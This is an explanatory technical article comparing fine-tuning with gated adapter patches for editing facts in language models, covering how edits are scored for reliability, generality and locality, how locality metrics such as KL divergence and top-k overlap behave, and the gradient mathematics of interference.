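# Patching a frozen model versus fine-tuning it: how each way of editing affects unrelated behaviour

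## What it means to edit a model

Model editing is a branch of machine-learning research on correcting particular answers of a trained language model without retraining the whole model. Language models contain errors, and some of their correct answers go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that might still rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK. Retraining on corrected data would fix such an answer, but large models cost too much to retrain for every handful of mistakes.

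Developers can correct a model in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues training the model's existing weights on new examples. Its simplest form, naive fine-tuning, trains on each correction by itself until the model gives the desired answer, and does nothing to protect other behaviour. Developers can instead freeze the existing weights and attach a small trainable module called an adapter. A patch is an adapter meant to correct the model's answers to particular inputs and leave its other answers unchanged. The usual claim is that naive fine-tuning damages unrelated behaviour and that patches do not. To judge this claim, readers need to know how a model produces an answer and how researchers score it.

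### Tokens, weights and a gradient step

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers used to compute the output from the input. A large model has billions of weights, and θ denotes the full set.

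Take the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", which comes from QAEdit, a benchmark that Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built to test editing on ordinary factual questions. The right answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose a model gives another name. Fine-tuning needs a number for how wrong the model is, the loss, and editing papers commonly use

L(θ) = −log p_θ(y | x)

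where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the desired answer y after the question x. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. For an answer several tokens long, the losses on the separate tokens add up.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every trainable weight a little in the opposite direction:

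θ_new = θ − α·∇L(θ)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. An early test of naive fine-tuning in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) used a variant of this step with a learning rate of 0.00001. Training stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, or after 100 steps. The loss in such a run includes only one question and its answer, so nothing in the procedure preserves the model's answers to other questions, such as the date of a London clock tower.

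### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that combine two operations. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It takes in a vector q, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point, and computes

FFN(q) = Act(q·K + b_k)·V + b_v

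Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, use this form, and it reads most easily from the inside out. Each column of the matrix K is a key. The product q·K compares q with every key and gives one number per key, large when the two point in a similar direction. The vector b_k shifts these numbers up or down. Act is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is a list of activations a_1, a_2 and so on, one per key. Each row of V is a value, the partner of one key, and the layer's output is a weighted sum:

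FFN(q) = a_1·v_1 + a_2·v_2 + … + b_v

So the layer behaves like a lookup in which many entries can match at once, to different degrees. (The keys and values here are unrelated to those in attention.) *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the layer the same way and says the number of keys is usually four times the dimension of q.

The evidence for this reading goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights. To find out what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key in the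 first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004%, but most values could not be interpreted this directly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's overall top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single pair. A single pair is therefore unlikely to hold the name of Grete Stern's husband. Hundreds of pairs contribute to that answer, and the same pairs contribute to other answers.

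Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right completion, and then restored one internal component at a time. At the last token of the name, restoring the middle feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of that probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. But a correction can be made somewhere other than where the model normally recalls the fact. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, fine-tuned three models at one location at a time, trying attention and feed-forward weights in every layer, and could make 1,000 corrections with near-perfect success at almost every location. So the key-value view explains well how feed-forward layers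 compute their output, but it does not determine which weights an editor should change.

### The editing problem and its three demands

Write f for the original model, x_e for the input to correct and y_e for the desired answer, where f(x_e) ≠ y_e. An editor is a procedure that takes all three and returns an edited model f′:

Editor(f, x_e, y_e) = f′

The edited model may have different weights, or the old weights and a new part. In both cases researchers make three demands of it.

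- Reliability: f′(x_e) = y_e. To "To whom was Grete Stern married?" the edited model answers "Horacio Coppola".
- Generality: f′(x) = y_e for every x that means the same as x_e. The edited model gives the same name for "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", the rewording in QAEdit.
- Locality: f′(x) = f(x) for every x that the edit ought not to affect. If the model answered "1859" to "When was the clock tower built in London?", it still does.

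Some papers use the names efficacy, generalization and specificity for the same three properties.

Any two of the demands are easy to meet without the third. A model that answers "Horacio Coppola" to everything is perfectly reliable and general. A lookup table placed in front of the model, which returns the stored name only when the question's wording matches exactly, is perfectly reliable and local. Huang and colleagues say such tables are a common stopgap in deployed systems, but that the slightest change of wording makes them fail. A method that scores well on locality alone may therefore have done very little.

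Researchers also differ over what locality should protect. Huang and colleagues require the edited model to stay accurate on unrelated inputs, so changing one wrong answer to another doesn't count against the edit. De Cao and colleagues want the edit to preserve every other prediction, right or wrong, because the people who run a model may have tested and analysed its existing behaviour at length. Mitchell and colleagues compare the full probability distributions before and after the edit, so their measure includes even shifts too small to change any answer.

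All three versions assume that some inputs should get a new answer after an edit and others should not. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. That set can include more than rewordings of the edited question. If the correction is that Boris Johnson is the UK's prime minister, then "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" is in scope although its answer is a country, and so is the true-or-false question of whether Theresa May holds the post. In the Grete Stern example, a question about Horacio Coppola's wife is in scope, while a question about Stern's birthplace is not, even though it contains her name and much of the same wording. The clock tower question is an easier test of locality. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and in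 practice the benchmark's choice of test questions determines it.

### One edit, a batch, or a sequence

In single editing, the researcher corrects one answer, tests the result, and then starts the next edit from a fresh copy of the original model, so side effects cannot build up. In batch editing, the researcher makes many corrections in one combined change. The Grete Stern question, for example, might be one of 1,000 in the same training run.

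Sequential editing applies corrections one after another to the same model. Huang and colleagues formalise it as a chain that starts from the original model f_0. At step t, if the current model already answers x_t correctly, it stays as it is. Otherwise

f_t = Editor(f_(t−1), x_t, y_t)

and earlier corrections must hold: f_t(x_k) = y_k for every past edit k. If Grete Stern comes first in a sequence of a thousand, the test is whether the model still names Horacio Coppola after the last edit. This setting resembles the life of a deployed model, whose users report errors over months, though an operator can also save up reports and apply them in groups. It is much the harsher test. Most of the editors in *The Mirage of Model Editing* left unrelated answers largely intact after one edit and had ruined them after a thousand.

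### Two ways of scoring an answer

An answer such as "Horacio Coppola" spans several tokens, say "Hor", "acio", "Cop" and "pola". Under teacher forcing, the tester checks the model's prediction for each token after giving it the question and the correct earlier tokens. If the edited model predicts "Juan" first, it gets that token wrong. The tester still supplies "Hor" for the next prediction, and the model may well get the other three tokens right and score three out of four. In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, so after "Juan" it isn't given the correct tokens that could lead it back to "Coppola".

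Training uses teacher forcing because it keeps learning stable, but in a test it reveals most of the answer to the model, including the answer's length. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b, an open model with eight billion weights. For a fine-tuning editor, with a short task instruction before each question, the share of matching tokens was 93.7% under teacher forcing and 80.0% under free generation. Both figures are for outputs cut off at the length of the correct answer. When a second language model judged whole answers instead, it accepted 75.1% of the outputs cut off at that length and 52.8% of those that ran until the edited model stopped. Without the cutoff, edited models kept repeating the answer or added false statements to it. Part of the drop from 75.1% to 52.8% therefore reflects a failure to stop cleanly, which is a real defect for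 a user but a different one from failing to learn the answer.

Across six editors and three models on the full QAEdit test, average reliability was 95.6% under the scoring customary in editing research and 38.9% under a more realistic protocol. The realistic protocol changed the prompt, generation method, stopping rule and judge together. Published success rates from the two protocols are not comparable, and older papers mostly report rates from the more lenient one.

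### The datasets

QAEdit holds 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering collections, with rewordings written by GPT-4. Three older datasets recur in the experiments.

- zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began as a reading-comprehension set by Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, with several wordings for each kind of fact, such as "Who is x's spouse?" and "Who did x marry?".
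- CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues compiled, contains 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt, each with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects that ought not to change.
- FEVER, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, contains 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia, labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information; editing papers use a two-label version and ask the editor to flip a verdict.

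### The claim, premise by premise

The case against fine-tuning rests partly on early experiments with small models. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers on one correction at a time, the models kept about 87% of their other predictions in fact-checking and 68% in question answering. But training only the first layer raised those figures to 99% and 91%, although in fact-checking the correction then carried over to just 42% of rewordings.

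The claim that patches are safe where fine-tuning is not combines five premises, and each could be false while the others hold.

1. Training shared weights on one input changes the model's answers to other inputs. This effect is interference.
2. The resulting damage is inherent in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues dispute this in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*: they attribute the poor record of fine-tuning to the habit of training on each correction to completion before moving to the next.
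3. Freezing the original weights and adding few parameters prevents the damage. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping all original parameters. Yet frozen weights do not guarantee unchanged behaviour, because an adapter that acts on every input can alter every answer.
4. A gate, the part of a patch that determines for each input whether the patch acts, confines the change to the edit's scope. In the system of Mitchell and colleagues, an input that the gate places outside the scope of every stored edit gets the original model's answer. The protection is as good as the gate's judgement of scope.
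5. The patch still delivers the edit, on rewordings as well as on the original question, and when the model generates freely. A patch that never acts has perfect locality and corrects nothing.

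## Locality and how it is measured

Locality requires f′(q) = f(q) for every question q outside the edit's scope. The size of any departure from this is

d(f(q), f′(q))

where d measures how far apart the outputs of the original and the edited model are. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, give the definition in this form, and it leaves out the correct answer. Like De Cao and colleagues, they count a change to a wrong answer as damage. That standard suits the claim about fine-tuning, since an accidental repair is as good a sign of changed behaviour as an accidental error.

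To get a number, researchers have to choose d and a sample of questions. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, use a simple d. They feed both models the same question and the same reference answer under teacher forcing, and count the positions at which both models rank the same token first:

Locality = average over q of (positions where the top tokens of f and f′ match) / (all answer positions)

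The reference answer serves only as input text for the two models, so it doesn't matter whether the original model's own answer matched it. An unedited model scores 100% by construction. Many published locality figures use other formulas, under which an unedited model may score 80%, 38% or close to zero.

### Accuracy on a fixed answer

A common substitute is the share of test questions that the edited model gets right:

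Accuracy(f′) = share of questions q with f′(q) = y_q

where y_q is the answer stored in the dataset. Some researchers compute it on the test set that the model was originally trained for, others on a sample of unrelated facts. *MuEdit* (2026), an editing paper from November 2026, still scores locality in this way, as top-1 accuracy against one fixed answer per prompt.

A model's accuracy on unrelated questions can stay the same even when an edit changes many of its answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 unrelated questions correctly, and an edit breaks ten of those answers while correcting ten others. Accuracy is still 60%, although at least 20 answers have changed. Wrong answers can also change into other wrong answers, which doesn't affect accuracy. Meng and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The original model wrongly gave astronomy as the physicist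 Robert Millikan's field. After fine-tuning on the false statement that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it gave the study of "the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". The edit had clearly changed the model's answer about Millikan, but an accuracy test would count one error before and one error after.

### Accuracy on neighbouring facts

Random unrelated questions have a further weakness, which Meng and colleagues noticed in zsRE. The questions come from so large a space of facts that few of them lie near the edit, where damage is most likely. Their CounterFact dataset therefore asks about neighbours, meaning other subjects that share the edited subject's original answer. If the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a neighbouring prompt asks for the native language of Montesquieu, who also spoke French. The usual score on such prompts is

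Neighbourhood score = share of neighbouring prompts with P′(o_c) > P′(o*)

where P′ is the edited model's probability, o_c is the true answer (French) and o* is the answer that the edit introduced (English). The related neighbourhood magnitude averages the difference P′(o_c) − P′(o*).

The measured effect on unrelated behaviour depended heavily on the choice of questions. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on one fact at a time, accuracy on unrelated zsRE questions fell from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact, the same kind of fine-tuning cut the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%.

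But the neighbourhood score compares only two answers. If the edited model now gives Spanish as Montesquieu's language, the prompt still passes as long as French remains more probable than English. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) report a real case of the same kind, in which an edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican".

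Jeong and colleagues measured how often unrelated predictions change to something other than the edit's new answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 CounterFact statements, with a loss that stops raising an answer's probability once it is high enough but does nothing else to protect other behaviour. The top prediction changed at 98% of the tested positions, but it changed to a token of the new answer at only 19% of them. On zsRE, 49% of predictions changed, and fewer than one in 500 of those changes was to a token of the new answer. A comparison between the old answer and the new one can therefore miss most of the damage in these runs.

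The wording of the prompt also affects measured locality. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues placed the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They tested three editors with single edits to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. ROME and MEMIT use a formula to calculate changes to feed-forward weights. The third fine-tunes one layer, with a cap on how far any weight can move.

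| GPT-J after one edit | Neighbourhood score, plain prompt | Neighbourhood score, edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

Adding a sentence to the test prompts changed which editor measured as more local. MEMIT did best on the plain prompts, and fine-tuning did best on the longer ones. With the longer prompts, the two formula-based editors lost more than 40 points each and fine-tuning lost 25. Some of the drop comes from the prompt itself, because the unedited model also lost 20 points.

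### Retention and capability

In sequential editing, the score for whether earlier corrections hold after t edits is

Retention = share of earlier edits k < t with f_t(x_k) = y_k

Retention partly overlaps with locality, because an earlier correction usually lies outside the scope of the newest edit, so f_t should agree with f_(t−1) on it. But f_t should differ from the original model f_0 on every corrected question. A locality test that uses f_0 as its reference must therefore exclude the scope of every edit in the sequence.

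Measuring only whether a model retains its edits can miss severe damage to unrelated behaviour. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on CounterFact statements one after another. They measured reliability on the final model, so the figure covers every edit in the sequence. After 500 edits, reliability was 100% and locality was 1.5%.

Capability retention covers skills instead of particular answers:

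Capability retention = (average score of f′ on broad tests) / (average score of f on the same tests)

Jeong and colleagues average a model's scores on five tests of general skills, which cover school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, open factual questions, the sentiment of film reviews, and translation. Unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 62.11. After they fine-tuned it on 3,000 zsRE corrections with the batch procedure from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, it scored 62.10, so capability retention was almost exactly 100%. But locality was 51%, which means that about half of the model's top predictions on unrelated zsRE questions had changed.

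UltraEdit, which computes weight changes with linear algebra instead of training, showed a wider gap between capability and locality on CounterFact. The edited model scored 60.80 on capability, close to the original, but 6% on locality. The two measures can differ this much because most broad tests draw on skills that do not depend on any one fact, while locality questions test single facts. Readers need to know which measure supports a claim that an editor "preserves the model".

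### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Comparing a model's top answers before and after an edit can miss small changes. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, first used the locality check from EasyEdit, a widely used software library, and got identical scores in every comparison. Differences between editors appeared when it switched to measuring the absolute difference in token probabilities.

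KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two whole probability distributions. Write p(w) for the original model's probability of next token w, and p′(w) for the edited model's. Then

D_KL = Σ p(w) · ln( p(w) / p′(w) )

where the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. Tokens that the original model considered likely carry the most weight.

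Top-k overlap takes the k most probable tokens of each model and counts how many appear in both lists:

Overlap_k = |S_k ∩ S′_k| / k

With k = 1, this is the share of questions on which the most likely token stayed the same. A larger k also captures changes in which tokens are the next most likely, but not changes in their order.

Suppose an edit has taught a model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, who was Argentine. Stern's country of birth, Germany, is outside the edit's scope. The model has a vocabulary of only five tokens. The invented figures below are its next-token probabilities for a question about Stern's country of birth, before the edit and after two versions of it.

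| | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Argentina | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Austria | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Poland | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| France | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence from "before" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Top-1 overlap | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Top-3 overlap | 100% | 67% | 100% |

For edit A, the Germany row contributes 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.112 to the divergence and the Argentina row contributes 0.20 · ln(0.20/0.35) = −0.112. The other three rows bring the total to 0.12. The two edits do similar damage as measured by KL divergence. But if the model always gives its most likely token, a user would notice only edit B, which changes the answer from Germany to Argentina. Top-3 overlap is still perfect for edit B because the same three countries lead the list in a new order. No single measure at the bottom of the table is therefore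 enough to judge how much damage an edit does.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed using KL divergence on neighbouring prompts in 2023. Papers from 2026 still use different measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and top-k overlap alongside the usual specificity score. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) requires the probability of the original output to stay unchanged. In the example, this means tracking only the Germany row, which falls from 0.50 to 0.40 or 0.30.

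### Testing the tests

Liu and colleagues examined whether the usual scores measure locality. They first had unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 zsRE locality questions, and used a second language model to judge whether each response agreed with the dataset's stored answer. Only 33% did. On the other 67%, an accuracy score tests whether the edited model gives an answer that the original model did not give. For CounterFact, 51% of responses agreed with the stored answers.

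Researchers use two kinds of accuracy on zsRE, and both gave odd results on the unedited model. Exact-match accuracy requires the stored answer word for word. It was 0.5% even on the questions where the model agreed with the dataset, since a chat model may write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Token accuracy counts correct tokens under teacher forcing. It was 40.6% where the model agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it did not, so the score hardly depended on whether the model could recall the fact. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fluency, since a model that is given "Massachusetts" can easily predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

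Their main experiment varied the amount of protection and recorded which scores responded. MEMIT finds a change Δ to a weight matrix W by minimising

Σ_i ‖(W + Δ)k_i − m_i‖² + λ Σ_j ‖Δk_j‖²

The first sum covers the edits. Here k_i is the vector that reaches the matrix when the model reads question i, and m_i is the output that would lead to the desired answer. The second sum covers background text, for which Δk_j is the change in the matrix's output. The penalty λ sets the weight given to that change, so a smaller λ gives less protection. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in one batch at each of five penalties, from 1,500,000 down to 150, where the usual setting is 15,000.

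| Penalty λ | CounterFact: neighbourhood score | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | CounterFact: KL divergence | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3% | 100% | 0 | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 0.127 | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 74.3% | 0.539 | 43.1% | 38.4% |
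| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 | 42.9% | 29.4% |

On CounterFact, weakening the penalty by a factor of 10,000 changed the neighbourhood score by 2.6 points. Exact-match accuracy stayed between 22.2% and 23.8%, but top-1 overlap fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. At the usual penalty, the first token of the answer had changed on almost a quarter of the locality questions, although the neighbourhood score was less than two points below the untouched model's.

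In the zsRE columns, token accuracy rose after editing, from 38.5% to as much as 43.4%, so a paper that used it as its locality score would report an improvement. But the most likely first token had changed on more than half of the questions. The 2,000 edits probably taught the model to answer in zsRE's short-answer style, which would raise its accuracy on other zsRE questions without adding any knowledge of them. The rise in exact-match accuracy from 0.2% to 5.2% fits that explanation.

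The neighbourhood score was almost insensitive to the penalty only on Llama, so the evidence against using it is weaker for the other two models. As the penalty weakened, the score fell from 85.5% to 68.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 77.8% to 68.4% on GPT-2 XL. On both, it ranked the five settings almost exactly as top-1 overlap did. Token accuracy on zsRE tracked the penalty poorly on all three models.

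Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editors on CounterFact and zsRE and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If some editors disturb a model more than others, their order should be similar on both datasets. With Llama, τ averaged 0.93 for reliability and generality, 0.82 for the before-and-after measures of locality and 0.10 for the usual locality measures. Several of the ten editors are close relatives of MEMIT and have neighbourhood scores within 0.2 points of one another, so part of the disagreement between rankings comes from near-ties.

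Two well-known editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, show more clearly that the neighbourhood score can miss moderate damage, which is the range where most comparisons between working editors take place. AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's penalty with a projection intended to keep changes away from other knowledge. On CounterFact, their neighbourhood scores were almost the same, at 87.2% for AlphaEdit and 87.7% for MEMIT. But AlphaEdit had lower top-1 overlap (71.2% against 76.8%) and higher KL divergence (0.63 against 0.43), which both indicate more change to the model's outputs. The neighbourhood score does catch a collapse. It fell to 49.2% for RLEdit, which kept only 2.6% top-1 overlap.

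### WISE, and the need to read reliability alongside

One of the ten editors, WISE, is a patch. It stores edits in a side copy of some feed-forward weights, and a gate selects either the copy or the original. On CounterFact, WISE had the best locality of the ten, with 97.7% top-1 overlap and a KL divergence of 0.09, but its reliability was 18.0%, about ten points above the unedited model's 7.6%. MEMIT's overlap was 21 points lower than WISE's, and its reliability was 97.4%.

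An unedited model is perfectly local, so an editor that seldom acts also scores close to perfect on locality. With Qwen, WISE reached 99.4% overlap on CounterFact, but its edits had almost no effect, raising reliability only from 13.7% to 13.8%.

A method can make few successful edits and still change many unrelated answers. On zsRE with Llama, WISE raised reliability only from the unedited model's 38.1% to 40.6%, and the score on reworded questions fell from 37.6% to 2.0%. Yet top-1 overlap was only 53.1%, meaning that WISE changed the first token of nearly half the unrelated answers. Token accuracy, the usual locality score for zsRE, did not reveal this damage, since it was 39.3%, slightly above the unedited model's 38.6%.

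Whether WISE or MEMIT was more local on zsRE also depended on the measure. WISE kept the original model's top token more often, with 53.1% top-1 overlap against 46.0% for MEMIT. But MEMIT had higher top-10 overlap, at 71.6% against 57.5%, and its output distribution stayed closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.59 against 1.75.

These results are weak evidence about gated patches in general, because they come from one test with 2,000 edits in a batch, and WISE was designed for long sequences of edits. They still show why a locality figure should be reported with the model's reliability before and after editing.

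Averaging the figures into one score does not solve the problem. Jeong and colleagues report the mean of reliability, generality, locality and capability, though only as a descriptive summary. On CounterFact, the unedited Llama model has a higher mean (41.0) than UltraEdit (30.5), because its perfect locality and intact capability make up for having learned none of the edits. Meng and colleagues use a harmonic mean of reliability, generality and neighbourhood score, which stays low if any of them is low but does not show which one. Fine-tuned GPT-J scored 25.5 with perfect reliability and a very low neighbourhood score, while unedited GPT-J scored 23.6 with low reliability and a high neighbourhood score.

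A better safeguard is to count how often the edited model fails to apply the new behaviour when it should. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained adapters in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured "boundedness", which is accuracy on questions that resemble the training examples but to which the new behaviour should not apply. A model that never applied the behaviour would score 100%, so they also counted how often it was wrongly withheld. In one task, the model had to recognise whether a procedure was complete. Adapters in the late layers had the highest boundedness, 82.0%, but they rejected 8.3% of the valid cases as incomplete and learned the task less well than adapters in the middle layers. Part of their high boundedness came from a general tendency to answer that procedures were incomplete.

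### Limits of the before-and-after measures

Liu and colleagues compute KL divergence and top-k overlap only at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They chose this point to avoid the fluency effect that inflates token accuracy, and they acknowledge that it does not capture the rest of the generated text. For example, if a model writes 1859 as the tokens "185" and "9", an edit that changed its date for the London clock tower from 1859 to 1858 would leave the first token the same, and top-1 overlap would record no change.

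The opposite error is also possible. A chat model might begin its answer with "The" before an edit and with the bare date afterwards. Top-1 overlap counts this as a change, which it is under the definition, even though the model still knows the date. If the zsRE edits did teach Llama a terse style, some of the large drop in overlap on zsRE reflects style instead of lost knowledge. Top-1 overlap cannot separate the two. A judge that reads complete answers from both models could, but it would take more resources.

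The main experiment is also partly circular. It compares locality measures against the strength of a penalty on changes inside the edited layers. KL divergence measures change at the output, which would be expected to vary with changes inside those layers. Liu and colleagues concede that the strength of the penalty does not by itself determine locality. These problems weaken the perfect rank agreement as evidence for the new measures, but they do not justify using a score that rises when protection is removed.

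The largest gap in the comparison between fine-tuning and patching is that none of the ten editors is plain fine-tuning. Jeong and colleagues partly fill this gap by measuring KL divergence at every answer position on unrelated CounterFact prompts, after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The divergence was 10.1 for batch fine-tuning, 4.8 for AlphaEdit, and 1.1 for fine-tuning with extra loss terms that penalise drift. These values cannot be compared directly with those of Liu and colleagues, because the measured positions and the editing schedule differ. Jeong and colleagues also tested no gated patch, so neither study compares fine-tuning with a gated patch on the same before-and-after measure.

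## Interference: why training on one input changes the answers to others

The case against fine-tuning starts with interference. A short calculation shows why interference is almost unavoidable when inputs share weights, and which inputs it affects most.

### One gradient step and its effect elsewhere

Let z(x) be the list of scores that a model computes for input x, with one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The matrix J(x) holds the derivative of every score with respect to every weight, with one row per score and one column per weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss on x is

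∇L = J(x)ᵀ · g(x)

where g(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores. A gradient step therefore changes the weights by −α·J(x)ᵀ·g(x). Multiplying that change by J(x′) gives its effect on another input x′:

Δz(x′) ≈ −α · J(x′)J(x)ᵀ · g(x)

The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate when the step is so small that the derivatives hardly change along the way. Ren and Sutherland (2024) build their analysis on it in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, adding a factor that converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

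The last factor, g(x), is the error on the training input. With the usual loss, it equals the model's probabilities minus the desired ones. If the model gives "Juan" a probability of 60% and "Hor" 1% on the Grete Stern question, the entry for "Juan" is 0.60 and the entry for "Hor" is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99. The step lowers the score for "Juan" and raises the score for "Hor". As the model learns the answer, g(x) shrinks towards zero.

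The middle factor, J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, determines how much of this push reaches x′. Each of its entries is a sum over all trainable weights:

Σ_w (effect of w on a score at x′) × (effect of w on a score at x)

A weight adds nothing to the sum if it has no effect on the model's answer to one of the two inputs. If some weights affect both answers, the sum is zero only if the positive and negative terms cancel exactly, and nothing in ordinary training makes them cancel.

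In part of the feed-forward layer they cannot cancel at all. The layer's output is a sum of values weighted by activations, so the effect of training the values passes from x to x′ in proportion to

a_1(x)·a_1(x′) + a_2(x)·a_2(x′) + …

ReLU activations are never negative, so the sum is zero only if the two inputs activate none of the same pairs. Two inputs that each activated a random 10% of a layer's 4,096 pairs, the low end of the range Geva and colleagues found, would still share about 41.

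The formula also shows why a gated patch is appealing. If developers freeze the original weights, J has columns only for the patch's weights. If the gate keeps the patch off at x′, every derivative in J is zero there, so the interference is zero too.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the middle factor with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but hardly affected images that look different. These effects added up over many steps, and the network gave images of a 4 a noticeably higher probability of being a 9 than of being most other digits.

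### The linear case in numbers

A single weight matrix W shows the effect exactly. It turns an incoming vector k, the key, into the output Wk. (In the feed-forward layer, the key for the value matrix is the list of activations.) Suppose the output at k is off by e. Many changes to W would correct it, and the smallest is

ΔW = e·kᵀ / |k|²

because any part of a change that is perpendicular to k makes the change larger without affecting the output at k. A gradient step on the squared error, with a step size of 1/|k|², gives the same ΔW. At another key k′ the output shifts by

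ΔW·k′ = e · (k·k′) / |k|²

If a matrix has one output, the key is k = (3, 4) and the error is e = 1, then |k|² = 25 and ΔW = (0.12, 0.16).

| Key | Calculation | Shift in output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the edited input | 0.12·3 + 0.16·4 | 1.00 |
| (4, 3) | 0.12·4 + 0.16·3 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0.12·4 − 0.16·3 | 0.00 |

The key (4, 3) receives 96% of a correction meant for (3, 4), and the perpendicular key (4, −3) receives none. Whether the 96% is damage depends on what the edit is meant to cover. If (4, 3) represents "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?", the edit has correctly carried over to a rewording. If it represents a question about another photographer's husband, the edit has probably broken a correct answer. Generality and interference come from the same term, so a method that reduces all overlap will tend to reduce generality along with interference.

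Now suppose (4, 3) does belong to another question, and a second edit restores its old answer. The second edit has to shift the output at (4, 3) by −0.96, and 96% of that shift carries over to (3, 4). This almost erases the first correction, reducing it from 1 to 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

The change (−3/7, 4/7) satisfies both demands, shifting the answer for (3, 4) by 1 and the answer for (4, 3) by 0. But it is 3.6 times as large as the original change, and it shifts the answer for (4, −3), which the first edit left alone, by −3.43. With only two dimensions, protecting one neighbour has changed the answer for another input. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and so more room to avoid such conflicts, but they also hold far more associations.

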